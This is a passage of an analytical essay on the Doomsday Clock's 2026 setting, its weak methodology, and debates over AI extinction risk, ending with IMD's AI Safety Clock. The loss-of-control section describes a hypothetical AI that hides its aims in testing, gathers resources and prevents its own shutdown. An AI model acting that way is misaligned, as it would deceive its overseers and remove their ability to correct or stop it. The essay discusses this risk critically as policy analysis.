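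At least one other member, Jon Wolfsthal, takes the danger seriously. Shapira read out a comment in which Wolfsthal praised Yudkowsky and Soares for making a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to human annihilation. Wolfsthal also called for governments to act together. Holz said this was consistent with the Board's statement. The statement does urge governments to act, but the Board has never endorsed the claim about annihilation.

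Holz has since used stronger language in public. According to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on American coverage, he called AI an "extremely urgent threat" in September 2026 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Asked about researchers who put the chance of extinction at about 10 percent, he said he was glad the world could finally discuss such risks.

### Loss of control or a normal technology

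Fear of extinction from AI has been common in the industry for years. According to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of leading American laboratories, signed a statement in 2023 asking the world to treat the risk as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. The signatures show that informed people were worried, but the one-sentence statement does not explain how extinction would happen.

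Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller argument. Developers train an AI system and keep what performs well rather than writing its aims line by line, so they may get a system that behaves as they want during training but has other aims. If it became much more capable than people, it could have reasons to gather resources and prevent anyone from shutting it down, whatever its aims were, and it could destroy people without hating them. Developers would have only one chance to get this right, because they could not correct a system that had already defeated them.

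This argument is strongest as a conditional. If companies build something far more capable than people without knowing how to control it, permanent loss of control is a reasonable fear. That everyone would then almost certainly die is a much stronger claim, because it also requires the system's aims to be incompatible with human survival and every human defence to fail.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Loss of control need not kill everyone, but Christiano also warned that most people could die. His warning is important because he had long been more optimistic, believing that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make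 it safe. He announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case against this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that better AI methods change the world only after people turn them into products and reorganize their work around them, which usually takes decades. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, since organizations can limit what it may do, monitor it, and test it in less important jobs first. A system that badly misinterprets its instructions should fail in those jobs, long before anyone trusts it with something critical.

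Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is greater than zero. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI over such a risk. Their argument is better than the Board's argument about the launch button because it explains why people might keep control even when AI has many links to the physical world.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people adopting AI cautiously and on tests that work. But armies already use AI in targeting, and a system could behave well in tests and badly later. When Holz asked why people could not innovate their way out of trouble with AI, Shapira said that they probably could if they had 50 years and a reset button. They would not get a second attempt if a system escaped for good. This is the main disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect many smaller failures that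 people can learn from.

Research has not settled whether AI is an existential threat. Holz told Shapira that his students had tried to reproduce published results on AI and AI safety and had failed in some cases. He thinks reasonable people disagree so much about the risk partly because the field is very young. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others use it more broadly, it adds, so two identical estimates may refer to different outcomes.

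The complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction is about priorities. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives become very rich. Legislators have limited time, and a company may benefit if the public thinks its product is immensely powerful. But a danger can be real even if executives exploit it, and some measures, such as outside testing, could help with both present and future harms.

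People who fear extinction do not necessarily think that today's models could cause it. In Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, calls the current risk "low" but worries that AI systems could improve themselves until they posed an existential risk. This is one employee's judgement, but it is compatible with Christiano's warning, which was about the very near future. If both are right, the safety of current models is weak evidence that more capable ones will be safe.

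## Whether the Clock's setting measures anything

Even if the Board agreed on how dangerous AI is, it would still have to combine that judgement with its views on nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats, and express the result in seconds. Critics have long doubted that the setting means anything.

### A number without a scale

Alex Barasch complained in Slate in 2018 that the Bulletin neither explained its method nor tried to quantify it. The journalist James Ball asked in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock* (2023) where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. He also objected that the hands have never been more than 17 minutes from midnight, which he compared to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99.

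People at the Bulletin largely concede the point. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who then chaired its Board of Sponsors, called the number "frankly arbitrary" in a January 2018 interview with The New Republic (*What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*). Holz told Shapira that groups of members write papers on their own subjects and present them to the whole Board, which talks until it reaches a consensus, but "there's no math involved". Langsdorf chose the original setting of seven minutes because it "suited my eye", according to The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* (2024).

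The Board therefore has a procedure but no scale that specifies how much worse the world must get for the hands to move ten seconds. Krauss advised people to watch the direction of the hands instead of their position, since it is easier to argue about whether the world has become more dangerous than about how dangerous it is. That is a reasonable defence of the Clock as a yearly verdict. But he also expected the steps to shrink near midnight, because people want some time left before doomsday. The size of a step then depends partly on how much time is left, so nobody can tell from the numbers whether the 30-second move in 2018 reflected a bigger change than the four-second move in 2026.

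Joseph Cirincione, a veteran nuclear policy expert, has a similar worry. "What does it mean to go from 89 seconds to 75 seconds?" he asked in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026). He would still keep the Clock, because no other symbol of nuclear danger has attracted as much attention.

The Conversation accepts that the setting is subjective and imprecise but replies, much as Squassoni did, that the Clock is a metaphor. This is a good answer to anyone who mistakes 85 seconds for a measurement. But a metaphor is not evidence for Holz's factual claim that 2026 is the most dangerous moment in the Clock's nearly eighty-year history.

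Ball goes too far when he says that only its secular grounds separate the Bulletin from a doomsday cult. The Bulletin publishes its reasons and has moved the hands back eight times, often after arms control agreements. Someone who simply announces the end of the world every year has no reason to do that.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker accuses the Bulletin of inconsistency because the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but at five minutes in the far calmer year of 2007. Mediaite's *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously* adds that the hands moved back to 12 minutes in 1963, when the Cold War was still decades from ending.

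The Clock's hands did not move during the Cuban missile crisis, although the Bulletin's contributors were aware of the danger. On 24 October 1962, the chemist Harrison Brown began a guest editorial for the magazine on a flight to Washington, unsure whether anyone would ever publish it. "Midnight is upon us," he wrote, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*.

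Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor who set the Clock until his death in 1973, said it was meant to show basic changes in the continuous danger of the nuclear age, not the "ups and downs" of the struggle for power. By that rule, a crisis of about two weeks need not move the hands, but the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests could, because its effects might last for years.

Rabinowitch's rule explains 1962 well, but it fits less well with how the Board now compares each year with the last. A move of one second, as in 2025, hardly seems to reflect a basic change in the human condition.

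The 2007 setting also came from a board rather than a single editor, and it covered climate change as well as nuclear weapons. Pinker was therefore comparing two different judgements, which weakens his charge of inconsistency and the Bulletin's "closest ever" headlines equally.

The number of weapons also complicates those headlines. In the mid-1980s, when the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight, there were roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons, according to The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock*. Holz puts today's number at about 13,000 and agrees that fewer weapons make war less likely. He can still point to the collapse of arms control and to newer threats, but how much weight these should have against the smaller arsenals is a matter of judgement.

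### One pair of hands for several threats

The Bulletin's directors argued about widening the Clock's scope. Kennette Benedict, then executive director, told Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that some feared adding climate change and other technologies in 2007 would dilute the Bulletin's mission. She does not regret the change, and argues that the founders were interested in the benefits and harms of all sorts of technologies.

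Alex Wellerstein (2023), a historian of nuclear weapons, thinks in *Nuclear threats?* that climate change may need its own symbol. He points out that nuclear danger can rise within a week and cool within a year, whereas climate change neither appears suddenly nor resolves quickly. Tristin Hopper made a stronger claim in the National Post in 2018, arguing that climate change is far less serious than total nuclear destruction.

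Holz partly agrees with Hopper. He told Shapira that climate change by itself is not on the level of a full nuclear war over the coming decades. But it could drive tens or hundreds of millions of people from their homes and cause wars over water and farmland, and one of those wars could become nuclear. These links are a good reason to study the threats together, but they do not show that one number can describe them all.

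Anders Sandberg, who studied global catastrophes at Oxford, warned in 2016 that the Clock's "grab bag of threats" could cause paralysis. A reader who learns that the hands have moved four seconds doesn't know whether to worry about missiles, emissions or laboratories, which need different policies.

Adding AI to the mix of threats makes the Clock's setting harder to interpret. An AI tool that helps someone design a pathogen belongs under both biology and technology, so the Board could easily count the same danger twice. The evidence is also uneven. Holz thinks history allows real estimates of nuclear risk, but sees a "cloud of uncertainty" around AI. A single setting cannot show that the Board is much surer about some threats than others.

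### Politics and permanent alarm

Conservative critics think the Clock reflects the politics of the people who set it. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) blames an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events" that treats the United States as the main source of instability. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) compares the move to 85 seconds with a political performance. Cirincione has the opposite complaint. He expected that, because experts like to appear non-partisan, the Board would avoid the subject of President Trump's mental state, and it did.

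The record does not fit a simple preference for one American party. The hands moved back in 1988, under Ronald Reagan, and reached their farthest point from midnight in 1991, under George H. W. Bush. They moved ten seconds forward in 2023, under Joe Biden. Keith Payne raised a deeper disagreement, about arms control, when he argued in National Review in 2010 that the Clock gave too much weight to treaties and nuclear testing. Someone who thinks a strong arsenal prevents war better than a treaty does will see many of the Board's decisions as mistakes, even if the Board treats both parties alike.

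The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* makes a fairer point, that the settings are political judgements and would get less respect if they came from a "Bulletin of the Political Scientists". Someone can know how a warhead works without knowing whether Russia will use one. But the Board has long included policy specialists, including Squassoni. After the Clock moved to 100 seconds to midnight in 2020, she and Jon Wolfsthal debated its value with two sceptics from outside the Board, Miles Pomper and Benjamin Friedman, according to War on the Rocks' *The Method (or Madness) of Counting the Seconds to Doomsday*.

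Ball also worries that constant alarm makes people give up. He argues that hope matters at least as much as fear, and that 90 seconds sounds as if it is already too late. Holz thinks complacency is the greater danger, because leaders who see no problem are more likely to stumble into a war. Krauss said the Clock could offer hope too, since the Bulletin explains what would move the hands back.

Both sides rely on weak substitutes for evidence about the Clock's audience. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* reproduces a passage in which Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The question was not about the Clock, and someone who agreed could still vote for arms control.

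Alexandra Bell, president of the Bulletin, told 404 Media that traffic to the Bulletin's website was up and that people respond to the symbol. Traffic measures attention but doesn't show whether people do anything as a result. Bell also asked whether a plain statement from scientists would have the same reach as the Clock. Researchers could test the Clock's effect by giving some people the statement with the Clock and others the statement alone, and comparing what they remember and do.

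### From a probability to 85 seconds

Holz gave Shapira a personal estimate of the chance that civilization will end, from all causes, within about a century. He thought 30 or 40 percent most likely, perhaps up to 50, and would be shocked if the true figure were below 20. If the chance is 40 percent and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is about 0.51 percent, since a 99.49 percent chance of surviving each year gives about a 60 percent chance of surviving 100 years. Estimates of 30 and 50 percent give yearly risks of about 0.36 and 0.69 percent.

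The 85-second setting can't be derived from these figures. One could invent a rule in which the risk doubles whenever the time left halves, or one in which it rises in a straight line from zero at an hour before midnight. The table sets both rules to match Holz's 40 percent at 85 seconds and applies them to older settings.

| Setting | Yearly risk if it doubles as the time halves | Yearly risk if it rises in a straight line |
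|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes (1991) | 0.04% | 0.37% |
| 7 minutes (1962) | 0.10% | 0.46% |
| 89 seconds (2025) | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| 85 seconds (2026) | 0.51% | 0.51% |

Both rules fit the present setting exactly, but their results for 1991 differ by a factor of almost nine. Under the first rule, the move from 89 to 85 seconds adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. The gap between Holz's 30 and 50 percent is about fifteen times as large. If the seconds stood for probabilities, the 2026 move would represent a change in risk far too small for anyone to detect.

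The assumption of constant risk matters too. If all the danger fell within the next 20 years, the same 40 percent would mean about 2.5 percent a year.

Estimating the risk from history has different problems. Sandberg (2015), in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight*, put the chance of nuclear war at 1.4 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.036 to 5.1 percent. His figures match a standard method that starts by treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely, then updates on 70 years without a nuclear war. The average estimate is 1/(years + 2), or 1/72. By 2026 the same formula gives 1/83, or 1.2 percent. Each year without a nuclear war lowers the estimate, whatever happens to treaties or arsenals, while the Clock moved from three minutes to midnight to 85 seconds over the same period.

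Sandberg himself warned that the exact-looking 1.4 percent depends on doubtful assumptions. He concluded that the Clock measures the "strong feeling of urgency" of the people who set it, rather than time or probability. This is the most accurate description of the setting, but the setting is an incomplete record of opinion. The Board publishes only the number its members settle on, not how far they disagree, which a survey would show.

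Holz is working on a "doomsday equation" that would list each danger, its likelihood and its effect on the others, and he would like it to inform the Clock's setting. He has found that even mild links between the dangers radically change the total risk. Someone would still have to use judgement to choose the inputs, but critics could see which ones they disagreed with.

### How much AI moved the hands

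Nobody can work out from the Clock's settings how much AI contributed to them. The Board moved the hands ten seconds in 2023, when its statement did not name AI, and left them in place in 2024, when AI first had its own heading. It gave several reasons for each later move. AI's part in the settings also has no clear starting date, because AI was already among the Clock's stated concerns in 2015, according to The New York Review of Books.

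The Clock's unchanged setting in 2024 does not show that the Board thought AI was harmless. The Board may have thought the added danger was too small to move the hands, or that better news elsewhere offset it. Better news could also have offset some of AI's effect in 2026, so that year's four-second move is not an upper limit on the effect.

Holz personally puts the chance of losing control of AI by 2050 at 10 or 20 percent, a sizeable fraction of his estimate for doom from every cause. This suggests that AI could be a large part of the total risk, but the two estimates cover different periods and outcomes, and neither is the Board's.

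Even a finished equation might not give AI a single share of the risk. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.2 percent from nuclear weapons without AI, 0.1 percent from AI without nuclear weapons, and 0.5 percent with both, because AI also makes nuclear war more likely. AI alone accounts for a fifth of the total, but removing AI would cut the total by three-fifths, from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. Both shares are correct, and they differ by the risk that AI and nuclear weapons cause together.

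### A separate clock for AI

A clock that covered only AI would avoid some of this. IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, launched one called the *AI Safety Clock* in September 2024, at 29 minutes to midnight. It tracks how sophisticated AI systems are, how far they can act without people, and how well they can affect the physical world. It also takes regulation into account. The school's staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and add expert opinion.

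The clock stood at 20 minutes a year after its launch, according to IMD (2025). The latest reading, from March 2026, is 18 minutes. IMD (2026) attributes the last move to better language models, the spread of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the use of AI in critical infrastructure and the military.

Michael Wade, the professor who created the clock, wrote in Time that his warning was "based on hard data". The factors are clearer than the Board's broad question about whether the world is safer, but IMD's account of its methodology gives no weights for them and no rule for turning a new robot or law into minutes. The staff read widely, using a large number of news feeds, but that doesn't show they can measure danger.

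Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* makes a similar complaint and adds that Wade's job depends on money from a subsidiary of NEOM, Saudi Arabia's planned desert city. The funding is a reason to want an open method, but it does not show that the reading is wrong. Gizmodo prefers the Bulletin's clock for the research its experts publish, but admits that this clock may also look inscrutable.

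Midnight on the Board's clock means a global catastrophe from any human cause, while midnight on IMD's clock means the point at which uncontrolled AI could do significant harm. IMD's setting of 18 minutes to midnight therefore does not mean that AI is safer than the world as a whole. If the hands of IMD's clock kept moving at their average pace since the launch, they would reach midnight in the second half of 2028. But IMD says it cannot make such a forecast, and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket.
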